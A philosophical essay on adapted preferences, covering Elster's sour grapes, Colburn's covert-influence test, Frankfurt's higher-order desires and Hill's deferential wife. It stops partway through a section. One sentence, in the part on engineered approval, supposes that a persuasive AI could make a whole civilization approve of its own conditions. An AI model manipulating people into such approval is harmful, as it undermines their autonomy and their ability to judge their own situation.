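# Procedural and substantive tests for discounting adapted preferences

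## What adapted preferences are and why one might discount them

People often come to approve of the conditions they live in, including conditions that harm them. A common example in the philosophical literature is a woman in a very patriarchal society who eats less than she needs so that her husband and children can have more. There is enough food for everyone, but they eat more than they need and she becomes malnourished. She still values the sacrifice and defends it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, traces her preference to social pressure, saying she came to want the sacrifice because her society makes life very hard for women who refuse to live this way.

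Her approval seems like a reason to leave the household alone, and perhaps a reason to think she is doing well, but many people hesitate to treat it as either. The debate over adapted preferences is about when they are right to hesitate and how anyone could tell.

### Preference, adapted preference, discounting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to A, and A's preferring X does not mean that X is better. It is comparative, so a complete description of a preference must include Y as well as X.

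People often say that someone prefers X without saying what they prefer it to, which makes it hard to tell whether the preference has adapted. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a woman who enters a polygamous marriage in a Mormon community. If she prefers being a third wife to staying unmarried among the Mormons, she may simply have chosen the best option open to her, without any change in her preferences. It would be different if she preferred that marriage to life in a more egalitarian society. Pettigrew makes the same distinction with a gay man from a religious community that abhors his sexuality. The man might choose a relationship with a woman because he cannot bear to lose his community, which is a trade-off between two things he values. His preference has adapted only if he now favours relationships with women regardless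 of how they affect his place in the community.

An adapted preference is one shaped by the options or conditions its holder has faced. Most of the literature says "adaptive preference", and many authors mean something narrower by it. Pettigrew counts a preference as adaptive only if the person came to favour an option precisely because it was available and the alternative was not. His example is a lesbian in the UK in 2012 who could not marry the person she loved and came to prefer staying unmarried. Jon Elster, who coined the term, reserved it for unconscious changes in preference. The broad sense also includes preferences formed under threat or through regular exposure to one-sided information.

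In this broad sense, nearly everyone's preferences are adapted, and calling them adapted is not a criticism. A child who dreamed of singing opera and grows up wanting an ordinary career has adapted to the facts, and nobody trusts her career plans less for it. So adaptation alone cannot be the reason to distrust a preference. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey 2018) goes further and argues that if the preferences in the standard examples are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Even a reader who finds that claim too strong has to explain what else is wrong with these preferences.

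People may approve of their conditions because of their values or principles, not only their tastes. Enoch gives the example of a woman who supports her community's customs, and points out that values and principles can adapt to circumstances just as tastes can.

Discounting a preference means giving it less weight than it would normally get or, in the extreme case, none. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew imagines a host who offers a guest an ornament. The host has extremely altruistic preferences because a bullying family punished every wish for something of the host's own. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the guest to take the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than taking it without any offer, and surely less wrong than getting the offer by threats of violence. The host's offer still counts for something, but less than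 an ordinary offer would.

### What a preference is used for

How far to discount a preference depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

One use of preferences is as evidence of how a person is faring. Health surveys treat people's answers this way, and Daniel Hausman has proposed that policy-makers do the same with preferences. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* examines his idea that satisfied preferences can indicate well-being whatever well-being turns out to consist in. But this evidence can be misleading. The economist Amartya Sen observed that an ill-fed, unsheltered and sick person may still rank high in happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies", a line that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Discounting a contented answer here means treating it as an inaccurate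 measurement that better ones, such as body weight, can correct.

On some theories, though, well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Weighing the malnourished woman would then not show whether she is badly off, because if she truly prefers to go hungry, her low weight is a by-product of getting what she wants. Anyone who discounts her preference here must claim that satisfying it adds little or nothing of value to her life. Few people hold that satisfying just any preference constitutes well-being, according to the encyclopedia entry on preferences, and defenders of the theory tend to refine it.

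Approval can also change what other people may do. For example, an owner's consent makes a gift of what would otherwise be theft. Enoch explains this power by the value of autonomy, since people who could not permit and forbid things would have little control over their own lives. In politics, groups base decisions on their members' preferences, and rulers like to cite the approval of the ruled. Mill strongly condemned Mormon polygamy but held that the state should not forcibly intervene, because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch finds that conclusion hard to assess, and he faults Mill mainly for treating voluntariness as decisive without asking what conditions had shaped the women's will. Oppressed people's consent to their oppression may only show how deeply it affects them.

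A preference can serve poorly in one of these roles and well in another. In a variant of the earlier example, food is short and the hungry woman's circumstances are unlikely to change. She may care more about her children's well-being than her own, or count on them to look after her later. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) follows the philosopher Serene Khader in arguing that preferring to feed them first may then be rational and a good guide to her own interests. But the preference is still a poor guide to what she is entitled to. A health service that sent its help elsewhere because she was content with less would be distributing it unjustly.

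Begon calls this preference "justice adaptive" but not "well-being adaptive". The reverse also happens. People who like only the music they grew up with might be better off with wider tastes, but nobody owes them wider tastes. A kidnap victim's attachment to the captor is adaptive in both senses, because the victim would be better off wanting to escape and is entitled to freedom in any case. Begon's distinction lets policymakers allocating healthcare set aside the mother's contentment without calling her irrational. A strict welfarist cannot draw this distinction, because on that view a person's interests directly determine what that person is entitled to.

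### Procedural, weakly substantive and substantive tests

A procedural test depends on how a preference arose or whether its holder endorses it, and sets no limit on what the holder may prefer. A substantive test uses a standard independent of the person's own approval, such as a list of goods or a measure of health. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and John Christman developed the best-known procedural tests. Substantive approaches include Martha Nussbaum's list of central human opportunities and Sen's comparisons of people's reported health with their actual health.

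The labels come from a debate about autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* surveys. Procedural theories, which have dominated that debate since the 1970s, define autonomy as reflecting on one's motives and values and revising them accordingly, whatever the outcome. Strongly substantive theories directly restrict what a person can autonomously prefer, and rule out preferring to be a slave. Weakly substantive theories require the person to have certain attitudes towards herself, such as self-respect or a robust sense of her own worth, but do not directly restrict what she prefers. The same division applies to discounting, but a critic can also judge that a preference is bad for its holder and still accept it as autonomous, as Khader does.

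Different tests can give different verdicts on the ornament. No plausible list of basic goods includes the ornament, and altruism is admirable in most people, so a substantive test gives no reason to discount the offer. A weakly substantive test might, if the host has come to believe that their own wishes do not matter. In Pettigrew's telling, the host endorses the altruism on reflection, so the offer passes any procedural test that depends on endorsement alone. Only a procedural test that examines the host's upbringing could give a reason to discount it. The malnourished woman's preference, by contrast, fails any substantive test that includes health among its standards, however she came by the preference and however firmly she endorses it.

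Pettigrew concludes that in cases like the ornament, the reason for discounting the preference must lie in its history. But outside influence alone cannot be the reason, because it shapes nearly all preferences. Even unjust pressure does not always undermine consent. Pettigrew describes Holt, who never wanted children and has one only to escape a partner's pressure and the stigma and penalties their society attaches to childlessness. Through raising the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as part of forming a bond, and begins to value being a parent. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from close attention to parenthood itself.

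He contrasts this with a patient who agrees to a risky experimental operation. Left untreated, the illness would end the patient's working life, and the novels, films, school lessons and parents the patient grew up with all taught that only productive lives have value. Threats, like those behind the host's altruism, leave a person little freedom to decide what to prefer. One-sided information may leave that freedom intact but take away what the person needs to use it, such as access to other ways of thinking. This seems right about the cases as he describes them, but it is harder to apply to real people because it requires knowing which mechanism was at work. Someone who came to love parenthood through attention may sound exactly like someone who came to love it because the alternative was punishment.

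### False alarms and misses

Any test can mistakenly discount a preference that should count (a false alarm) or accept one that should be discounted (a miss).

A test can easily avoid one of these errors if it ignores the other. The philosopher Uma Narayan proposes to treat a choice as autonomous so long as the chooser is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced her. She wants to limit the grounds on which a state may interfere, and a standard that low will wrongly discount few preferences. But it would also accept the malnourished woman's preference, and probably that of the host with the ornament. Discounting every adapted preference would catch all the bad ones, but Pettigrew notes that, since almost all preferences are adapted, this would leave very little presumption against interfering with anybody.

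Critics of paternalism worry that observers will discount preferences they should respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that autonomy is a barrier against unchecked interference, and that people who lack it, like young children, invite care, paternalism and possibly pity. An observer who wrongly discounts an adult's preference treats the adult as someone who lacks autonomy. The adult may also lose the best option available. Enoch argues that if a polygamous marriage really was a woman's best option, taking it away without changing the conditions that made it so adds insult to injury.

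Such mistakes are easy to make. Robeyns reports three that Khader warns against: treating a lack of options as a fact about someone's psychology, misreading a trade-off between different parts of well-being, and failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Some groups already tend to be disbelieved, and *Disability, rationality, and justice* (Begon 2018) describes pervasive mistrust of them as an epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs them as knowers.

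One of two worries Begon discusses is that if everyone takes the satisfaction of mistreated people at face value, the mistreatment may go unrecognised and uncorrected. Robeyns cites evidence suggesting that this worry has some empirical basis. Tania Burchardt studied people in the 1970 British Cohort Study and found that among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether they did so. A government that treated each decision to leave as a free choice would overlook this influence. How common such adaptation is remains unclear. David Clark, reviewing the question for development studies, found only limited support for the adaptation argument in the available evidence.

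Which error is worse depends partly on the role the preference plays. Suppose a nurse doubts the malnourished woman's report that she is well, and so weighs her. If the nurse is wrong, she has wasted a few minutes. Forcing the woman to eat because of the same doubt would be far more serious. Most defenders of the capability approach, which judges lives by people's real opportunities to do and be things, would not force her. They would insist that she have the opportunity to be well fed, but let her decide whether to eat. One can therefore discount what someone says about her condition and still respect her refusal to eat.

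### Approval that a system produces

Enoch's own proposal is meant to miss fewer adapted preferences without discounting every preference. He holds that if unjust conditions that violate a person's rights shaped a preference in the appropriate way, choices based on it are not autonomous, even if the person endorses it. Pettigrew replies by describing a system designed to produce exactly the preferences it will later satisfy. In his example, the roles open to women require caring for others, and the roles open to men reward pursuing one's own interests. Women become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more self-centred, neither to an extreme, and everyone gets a role that suits them.

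If the women's preferences are sound, their society seems not to be oppressive, since it satisfies them. But on Enoch's criterion, whether the preferences are sound depends in part on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that this circle leaves no fact of the matter, so that more investigation would not help. An independent standard of justice could break the circle, but it would need its own defence. The inhabitants' contentment cannot provide that defence, because the system would have produced it whether or not it was oppressive.

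Approval is engineered when a person or system deliberately causes people to approve of their own conditions. A persuasive AI might one day do this to a whole civilization, whose members would then report that they were doing well and endorse the way they lived. The main question is which test, if any, can distinguish engineered approval from approval worth trusting.

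## The fox and the grapes: preferences that follow the available options

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach the grapes hanging from a vine, so he says they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to explain how people stop wanting things they cannot get. His account is procedural because leaving grapes uneaten is not wrong in itself, so any fault must lie in how the fox came to prefer doing so.

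Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, was worried about a form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On this view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he cannot have them. Elster opens the chapter on adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* by asking why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice if those wants may come from a process that settles the choice in advance.

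### How the preference changes

At first the fox wants the grapes because he expects to enjoy them. Then he comes to believe that he cannot get them, which frustrates him. An unconscious drive lowers his opinion of the grapes until he no longer wants them, and his frustration goes away. He now sincerely reports that he would rather not eat them.

The grapes have not changed, and the fox has learned nothing about how they taste. He thinks less of them only because he believes they are out of reach. His opinion would have fallen in the same way if he had overlooked a low branch and that belief were false.

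In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton explains why such preferences are a problem for utilitarians. One reason is that they may give no guidance. Suppose a woman prefers the city whenever she lives in the city and the country whenever she lives in the country. A planner who wants to satisfy her preferences will succeed wherever he puts her, so her preferences give him no reason to choose one place over the other. If people adapted this completely to everything, any policy would satisfy them. It also seems wrong to defend keeping the grapes from the fox on the grounds that he dislikes them, when he dislikes them because they were kept from him.

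### What Elster sets apart from sour grapes

A fox who climbed up, tasted the grapes and spat them out would end up with the same preference, but he would have learned something. Elster does not count preferences that change through learning and experience as adaptive. He also excludes precommitment, in which people deliberately narrow their own options. Someone who leaves her credit card at home to avoid spending money is acting on a preference she already has, whereas the fox's preferences changed in response to his narrowed options.

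Wishful thinking is a less clear case. According to Elster, it changes how a person sees the situation, while sour grapes change what the person wants. But the fox's complaint that the grapes are sour is a belief about them. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, suggests that Elster can separate the two only because he treats desires as having little content of their own. If wanting grapes partly consists in seeing them as sweet, then the fox's desire changes when he comes to see them as sour.

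The most important contrast is with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their wants to their limits. Stoics and Buddhists recommended something like this, and Elster thinks it can be good. In one of his chapter's epigraphs, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Elster adds that people with sour grapes usually belittle what they cannot have, often more than they need to. Character planners, he says, are more likely to raise their opinion of what they can have, and can match their wants to their possibilities exactly.

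These are only tendencies, though, and Elster is less clear about what distinguishes adaptation from planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds several suggestions in Elster's work but accepts none of them as it stands. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning is causal too, unless planners can escape causation. He says that adaptation happens unconsciously, but so does getting hungry, and we don't distrust the desire to eat for that reason. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while planners are guided by preferences about what to prefer. But a woman's wish to have only obedient desires might itself be a reaction to having few options.

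The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished sour grapes from character planning by what the person ends up preferring. According to Colburn, Bovens proposed that someone with sour grapes changes her ranking of particular things without reasoning about what makes things of that type desirable. Suppose a law firm rejects an applicant, and she decides that she would have hated working there. If she still thinks that high pay and difficult cases make a job good, and the firm offered both, her low opinion of it doesn't fit her reasons. A character planner would also revise her reasons, perhaps by coming to care more about free evenings.

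David Zimmerman objected that this focus on content is misplaced and leaves out important variants of adaptation. If the applicant's reasons had shifted unconsciously along with her ranking, for example, her views would fit together even though she had adapted. Zimmerman also worried about people with very few options who deliberately rid themselves of every desire that makes them unhappy. He called this self-abnegation and found it much more troubling than ordinary character planning, but he doubted that Elster could distinguish the two, since people do both consciously.

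Elster also treats desires that another person deliberately induces as a separate category, as Nussbaum points out. This puts engineered approval outside his definition. If a ruler persuades people to love the way they live, they need not have lost an option or felt any frustration for a drive of their own to relieve. Elster can still object to the manipulation, but not on the ground that their preferences are adaptive. The two categories overlap when a ruler takes options away and waits for people to stop wanting them. Their preferences then change just as the fox's did, even though the ruler was relying on this change.

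### Two signs of adaptation

Since the process is unconscious, the fox cannot report it, and an observer has to look for other signs. One sign is reversibility, which an observer could test by restoring the lost option and seeing whether the old preference returns. The woman who adapts to wherever she lives will favour the city again soon after moving back, while someone who learned from experience that she likes the country will probably still like it after returning to the city.

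This works best for people who once wanted the thing they lack. Nussbaum observes that most of the interesting cases involving women are different because they involve lifelong socialisation and a lack of information. A woman who never wanted to own land has no earlier preference to go back to. If a new law lets her own land and she still does not want any, she may have considered it and decided against it, or she may be following a habit formed under the restriction.

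Elster's other sign is whether the person is free to do otherwise. He argues that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped the want. For example, a monk who wants to stay in a monastery he could leave tomorrow has not adapted to being locked in.

The absence of this freedom proves much less. A monk whose abbot has locked the gate might want to stay for the same reasons he had when it was open. Having the freedom also proves less than Elster suggests, because preferences can take time to adjust to new options. If the gate was locked for thirty years and opened this morning, the monk is free to leave, but his wish to stay may still come from the years when he was locked in.

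Freedom to do otherwise is also a poor guide to whether someone's approval was engineered. People who have been talked into loving their way of life may be free to choose any alternative and want none. Elster's reasoning correctly implies that necessity did not shape their preference, but other people may have.

### The child who wanted to fly

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes two main criticisms of adaptive preferences. Elster and his followers say such preferences are not autonomous, while Nussbaum and Sen base their objection on the capability approach. Nussbaum thinks Elster's criticism cannot succeed without something like her own.

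Nussbaum draws her counterexamples from ordinary childhood wishes. A child wants to fly like a bird, gives up the wish after a while, and is probably better off for it. Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars but do not grow tall enough. She argues that these cases have the same structure as the fable. People fail to get something, see that they will not get it, and decide that such a life is not for them. They are not deliberately shaping their characters, and they were never free to do otherwise. But the change is often good, and it would be odd to encourage a short adult to keep longing for professional basketball.

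Elster suggests measuring how autonomous people are partly by how many things they want to do but are not free to do, since unfulfilled wants show that their preferences have not simply followed their options. Nussbaum calls this a somewhat romantic preference for striving and yearning. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that flying was worth desiring and that people could rationally envy birds. Nussbaum replies that she need not deny this, since she claims only that giving up the desire to fly is not necessarily bad.

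Elster was really thinking of feudal subjects who did not aspire to political equality or material comfort. The industrial revolution later set off a wave of discontent that Nussbaum considers very productive, both politically and economically. She agrees with him about these people, but asks how a contented serf differs from a child who has stopped wanting to fly, since both have adjusted to what they could not have. Her answer is that serfs had a right to what they stopped wanting, while nobody has a right to wings. To draw this distinction, Elster needs a theory of justice and central goods, which he does not offer.

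Elster might reply that other people, not nature, stood in the serf's way. That would distinguish the serf from people who stop wanting to fly or play basketball, and it requires no list of goods. But people also stop wanting things because others rightly prevent them. A boy who used to enjoy taking his classmates' lunch money may lose interest once the teachers make it impossible, and nobody thinks worse of his new preference. To separate him from the serf, Elster would have to say which restrictions are unjust. So Nussbaum seems right that looking at how a preference arose is not enough to condemn the serf's contentment while accepting the boy's new preference. But a theory of what people may do to one another might be enough to fill the gap, without a list of central goods. Enoch's proposal about preferences shaped by rights violations relies on such a theory.

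### Colburn's repair: influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn hopes to explain what is wrong with the fox's preference without ranking the things a fox might want. He begins with a gap in Elster's account. Elster says that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but he treats autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever is left after removing the desires shaped by certain irrational mechanisms. Sour grapes is one of those mechanisms, so saying that it involves a loss of autonomy does not explain what is wrong with it.

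Colburn takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge, if she reflects, that what she pursues is valuable, and her reflection must be free of influences that keep the decision from being her own. These include covert influences, meaning those that could explain a person's preference only if they were hidden from her.

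He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and at the interval people want ice cream. If asked why, they say that ice cream is nice. If they learn about the adverts, their explanation of the desire has to change. They may find reasons of their own for wanting an ice cream, or they may come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. In either case, the adverts no longer explain a preference that people sincerely hold as their own.

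An influence can go unnoticed without being covert. Someone who wants dinner may not have noticed that she missed lunch, but when she realises, she still wants dinner, and the missed lunch still explains why. So Colburn can distrust the fox's preference without also distrusting preferences that come from hunger.

The fox fails Colburn's test. He says he does not want the grapes because they are sour, but the real explanation is that he could not reach them. He could not keep believing they were sour if he knew this was his only reason for the belief. A character planner, by contrast, can say openly that she gave something up because she could not have it.

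The account also handles some of Nussbaum's counterexamples, though Colburn does not discuss them. A child who stops wanting to fly because people have no wings can admit the reason, and so can a singer who stopped aiming for the stage because her voice was not good enough. Neither preference depends on hiding the reason. Another failed singer might believe that opera is pompous and dull only because she failed. Under Colburn's test, her preference would be a failure of autonomy, even though she may be living perfectly well. That seems a fair description of her, but it gives others little reason to intervene.

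The serf's case is harder because serfs could be content for different reasons. One might tell himself that lords lead anxious and miserable lives, and believe it only because he can never be a lord, like the fox with the grapes. Another might say that he would have liked land of his own, but serfs do not get land, so he stopped thinking about it. He knows why he does not want it, so the cause is not covert. A third might deliberately train himself not to want anything a lord could refuse him, which is Zimmerman's self-abnegation. Colburn's account gives no reason to distrust the second or the third, although their lives may be just as hard as the first man's and a lord could cite their contentment just as easily.

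This does not quite refute Colburn, who claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is enough. He also allows that something may be wrong with a person's situation even when the way she adapted to it was innocent. But then an observer who looks for covert influence can learn which serfs deceived themselves and still not know whose contentment to discount.

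Colburn's account covers more cases of engineered approval than Elster's. It includes subliminal advertising, hypnosis and cult indoctrination, whether or not anybody first lost an option. The test is whether the influence has to stay hidden to work. A ruler who tells people he is trying to win them over, and succeeds with one-sided arguments, may not be influencing them covertly. Colburn also mentions a case, suggested by an anonymous referee, in which someone who has failed to change her own desires goes to an expert in covert persuasion. Her decision to use the expert's covert methods is not itself covert.

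### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dorsey's claim that adaptation is never the real fault threatens all of these accounts, and comparing cases shows why one might agree with him. If adaptation were the fault, adapted preferences should be faulty and similar unadapted ones should be better. But Nussbaum's child has adapted, and there is nothing wrong with her. And a rich woman might starve herself because a charismatic diet teacher has persuaded her that hunger is noble. She lost no options and had no frustration to relieve, but her preference looks no better than that of the malnourished woman who goes without for her family. So it seems that something else must be wrong in both cases, perhaps the harm to the women's health or the way they came to think about themselves. Colburn's repair arguably supports Dorsey. If the fox's fault is that the influence on him was covert, the cinema audience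 has the same fault, and the audience did not adapt to anything.

One could answer that a cause need not work alone. A lit match does not start a fire without oxygen, and lightning can start one without a match, but the match may still explain this fire. Similarly, adaptation and an unjust lack of options might together explain what is wrong in the serf's case, even though neither does so in every case. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but Dorsey could ask what adaptation adds once the injustice has been taken into account.

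The better reply is that we use preferences as evidence, and a person's approval is evidence that her conditions are good only if she would be less likely to approve of bad ones. Suppose she would approve of good conditions nine times out of ten and of bad conditions three times out of ten. Her approval should then triple an observer's odds that her conditions are good. But if she has adapted so thoroughly that she would approve nine times out of ten either way, her approval should not change those odds, even though her conditions may be good.

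On this view, adaptation does explain why one should discount the serf's contentment as evidence. It would also be a reason to discount the opera singer's. Her happiness in an office is poor evidence that she would have been less happy on the stage, but usually nobody needs to know whether she would have been. If a conservatory had turned her away for being a woman, and years later defended its policy by pointing to her contentment, one would discount that contentment at once. Her preference and the way it arose could be exactly the same in both cases, but in the second the conservatory is using her contentment as evidence.

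Dorsey could say that the explanation is that her approval is insensitive to her conditions, which drugs or propaganda could also cause. That seems right, but adaptation is still relevant when it causes the insensitivity. His argument is stronger when preferences are not being used as evidence. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, it does not matter that the want is poor evidence of anything. Similarly, even if the serf's consent is poor evidence about his conditions, that does not explain why it should fail to bind him.

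The reply also gives no reason to think that a contented person is badly off. An observer who learns that the serf would have been content with anything should stop relying on his contentment and look at his food, his health and what his lord can do to him.

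## The deferential wife: endorsement by one's own higher-order desires

A person can know what caused one of her preferences and still either wish she did not have it or be glad that she does. In the 1970s, Frankfurt and Dworkin based procedural tests on such attitudes. Roughly, they discount a preference if its holder would rather not act on it, and accept it if she wants to be moved by it. The hardest case for these tests is someone who is proud of a preference that seems to demean her.

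The moral philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife in *Servility and self-respect* (1991), first published in 1973. She wears the clothes her husband likes, entertains the people he wants to see and sleeps with him whenever he wants to. When a better job for him means moving to another city, she goes willingly and gives little weight to the friends she will leave behind. She forms few interests or ideals of her own, and ranks those below his. She loves him, but love does not fully explain what she does. She is happy, and glad and proud to serve him, but she does not do it in order to be happy or in exchange for getting her way on other matters.

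Hill wondered what could be wrong with the wife's deference if she sacrifices only her own interests, since nobody else then seems entitled to complain. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), he explains that he had thought servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings. They may not know that they are equal to others, or they may know it but care too little about it. This is a moral criticism of the wife's attitude, and it applies however she acquired that attitude and however firmly she endorses it.

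Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, adds the assumptions that nobody threatens the wife and that she has decent alternatives. Many real women defer because a divorce would ruin them, and Garnett compares them to someone who hands her purse to a mugger. The problem there is the mugger, not the victim's values. Hill's wife would defer even if she could easily leave. She may also be healthy and well fed, so a medical check can't settle her case the way it might settle the malnourished woman's.

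### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) argued that people, unlike other animals, can want to have or not to have particular desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted.

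A person can have a second-order desire to feel a certain desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. He does not want to take the drug, and might sensibly put it out of reach first. Someone has a second-order volition only when she wants a particular first-order desire to be her will, meaning that she wants it to move her all the way to action.

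Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and his second-order volition is that the desire to refrain should win. He identifies with that desire, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, and may even feel some aversion to it, but he does not care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks that this man's will is not free, since he would take the drug even if he wanted a different desire to win. But he still takes it of his own free will, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

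Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, but his distinctions suggest a simple test for discounting preferences, which would discount the unwilling addict's preference for the drug and accept the willing addict's. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. In later work he was somewhat stricter, requiring people to identify with a desire wholeheartedly, meaning without reservation or inner conflict.

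### Why the wife passes

The deferential wife wants to please her husband, and she wants to act on that desire. She might feel a pang about leaving her friends, but she would not want it to keep her from moving. She is as satisfied with her deference as the willing addict is with his craving. The philosopher Andrea Westlund, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives, remarks on how unambivalent the wife seems about her role. She would therefore still pass the test if it also required wholeheartedness.

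Frankfurt's test does discount some deference, such as that of a woman who gives way to her husband out of habit, resents it afterwards and wishes she could take her own friendships more seriously. Discounting her deference seems right.

Garnett argues that no small repair would make such a test catch Hill's deferential wife as well. Modern theories try to avoid a mysterious inner self, so they identify the self with some structure among a person's actual attitudes, such as the desires she endorses. But people vary widely, and almost any attitude could be central to that structure; for some people, it will be deference. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self.

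In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines a person A who admires B so much that A wants to be moved by whatever desire moves B, without knowing what that desire is. Frankfurt calls this case non-standard and doesn't discuss it further, but the wife seems to be in much the same position. If her husband wants certain guests, she wants to invite them, and if he had wanted others, she would have wanted to invite those instead.

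Garnett makes this the defining feature of what he calls practical deference. A person defers in this sense if she treats the fact that someone wants something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A patient who follows her doctor's advice is not practically deferential, because she relies on the doctor's judgement about her health. If she discovered that the doctor wanted to harm her, she would take the drug the doctor believed was best for her, not the one the doctor wanted her to take. Practical deference also differs from love. A loving daughter might refuse to let her elderly father move in with her because he would be better off in a care home, while a deferential daughter would take him in because he asked.

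This gives an observer a reason to discount many of the wife's preferences without denying that she endorses them. Her preference for the new city is good evidence of what her husband wants, but almost no evidence of whether she would be better off there. Her preference for deferring is different, since she might hold it whatever he thought about it. Garnett draws a related distinction, on which she may choose a deferential life autonomously, but that life has less autonomy in it because another person's will rules her from day to day.

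### What it means to identify with a desire

Frankfurt's test depends on whether a person identifies with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy points out that this could mean either acknowledging the desire or approving of it. Acknowledgement is too weak, because an unwilling addict may admit that the craving is part of him. Approval seems too strong, because most people have traits, such as a quick temper, that they do not fully approve of but that are still authentically theirs.

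If identification means approval, Frankfurt's test gives an especially odd result for the wife. Suppose she has one interest of her own, painting, and disapproves of it because it takes time away from her husband. When she gives in and paints, she acts on a desire she does not want to act on. The test would then classify her painting with the unwilling addict's drug-taking, and her deference as what she really wants. A friend trying to learn what she cared about for her own sake would probably pay more attention to the painting.

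### The regress

Even if the meaning of "identify" were clear, one could ask why the wife's second-order volition has any special authority. If it must be backed by a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth-order one, and so on without end. If it has authority without such backing, it is hard to see why her first-order desire needed a second-order volition to support it.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pressed this objection. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. People could be wantons about their second-order desires and not care which of those prevailed.

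Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty. He accepted that a person could in theory keep forming higher-order desires without limit, but thought that she could stop at some level without doing so arbitrarily. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. For example, a man may want, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can reply that the question does not arise, because his commitment has already settled it.

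Watson thought this reply either was lame or showed that levels of desire were not the fundamental idea. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to move to a higher level of desire, stopping there is arbitrary. If the commitment itself makes a desire the person's own, the hierarchy seems unnecessary, since she could commit herself directly to a course of action.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains, Frankfurt answered in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", that a commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. He argued that stopping there is hardly arbitrary. She could be mistaken, but that is true of all deliberation. By deciding, she also tries to overcome a division within herself and sets a constraint that will guide her other choices.

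This seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Someone who has no doubt that she locked the door is not being arbitrary when she doesn't go back to check. But she may have no doubt because she looked carefully, or because it never occurred to her that it might be unlocked. The wife's lack of reservations could likewise come from thinking about deference or from never questioning it.

Requiring wholeheartedness also makes the test worse at detecting adaptation, because people pass more easily the more completely they have adapted. If the wife began to wonder whether her friendships should matter more, she would no longer be wholehearted, and the test would start to discount her deference just as she began to think about it. The requirement produces false alarms too. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is an inescapable part of many decisions, especially for mixed-race people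 who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Their mixed feelings are not evidence that their choices are not their own.

Watson preferred to distinguish what people want from what they value. Their values are the principles and ends that they would say make for a good and defensible life, when calm and not deceiving themselves. In his example, someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong still recoils from it after she stops seeing any reason to stay married. Her aversion comes only from her upbringing, so it is not one of her values. This distinction would help with a wife who feels guilty whenever she refuses her husband but no longer thinks she owes him obedience, but not with Hill's deferential wife, who could calmly describe serving her husband as the best way for her to live.

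### Higher-order attitudes have causes too

Suppose the wife's parents taught her both to put men first and to be proud of doing so. Her pride is then not an independent check on her deference, because both came from the same lessons. Several philosophers, including Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman, have made this kind of objection to hierarchical tests. Oppression can affect people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves, and those judgements are sometimes only rationalisations.

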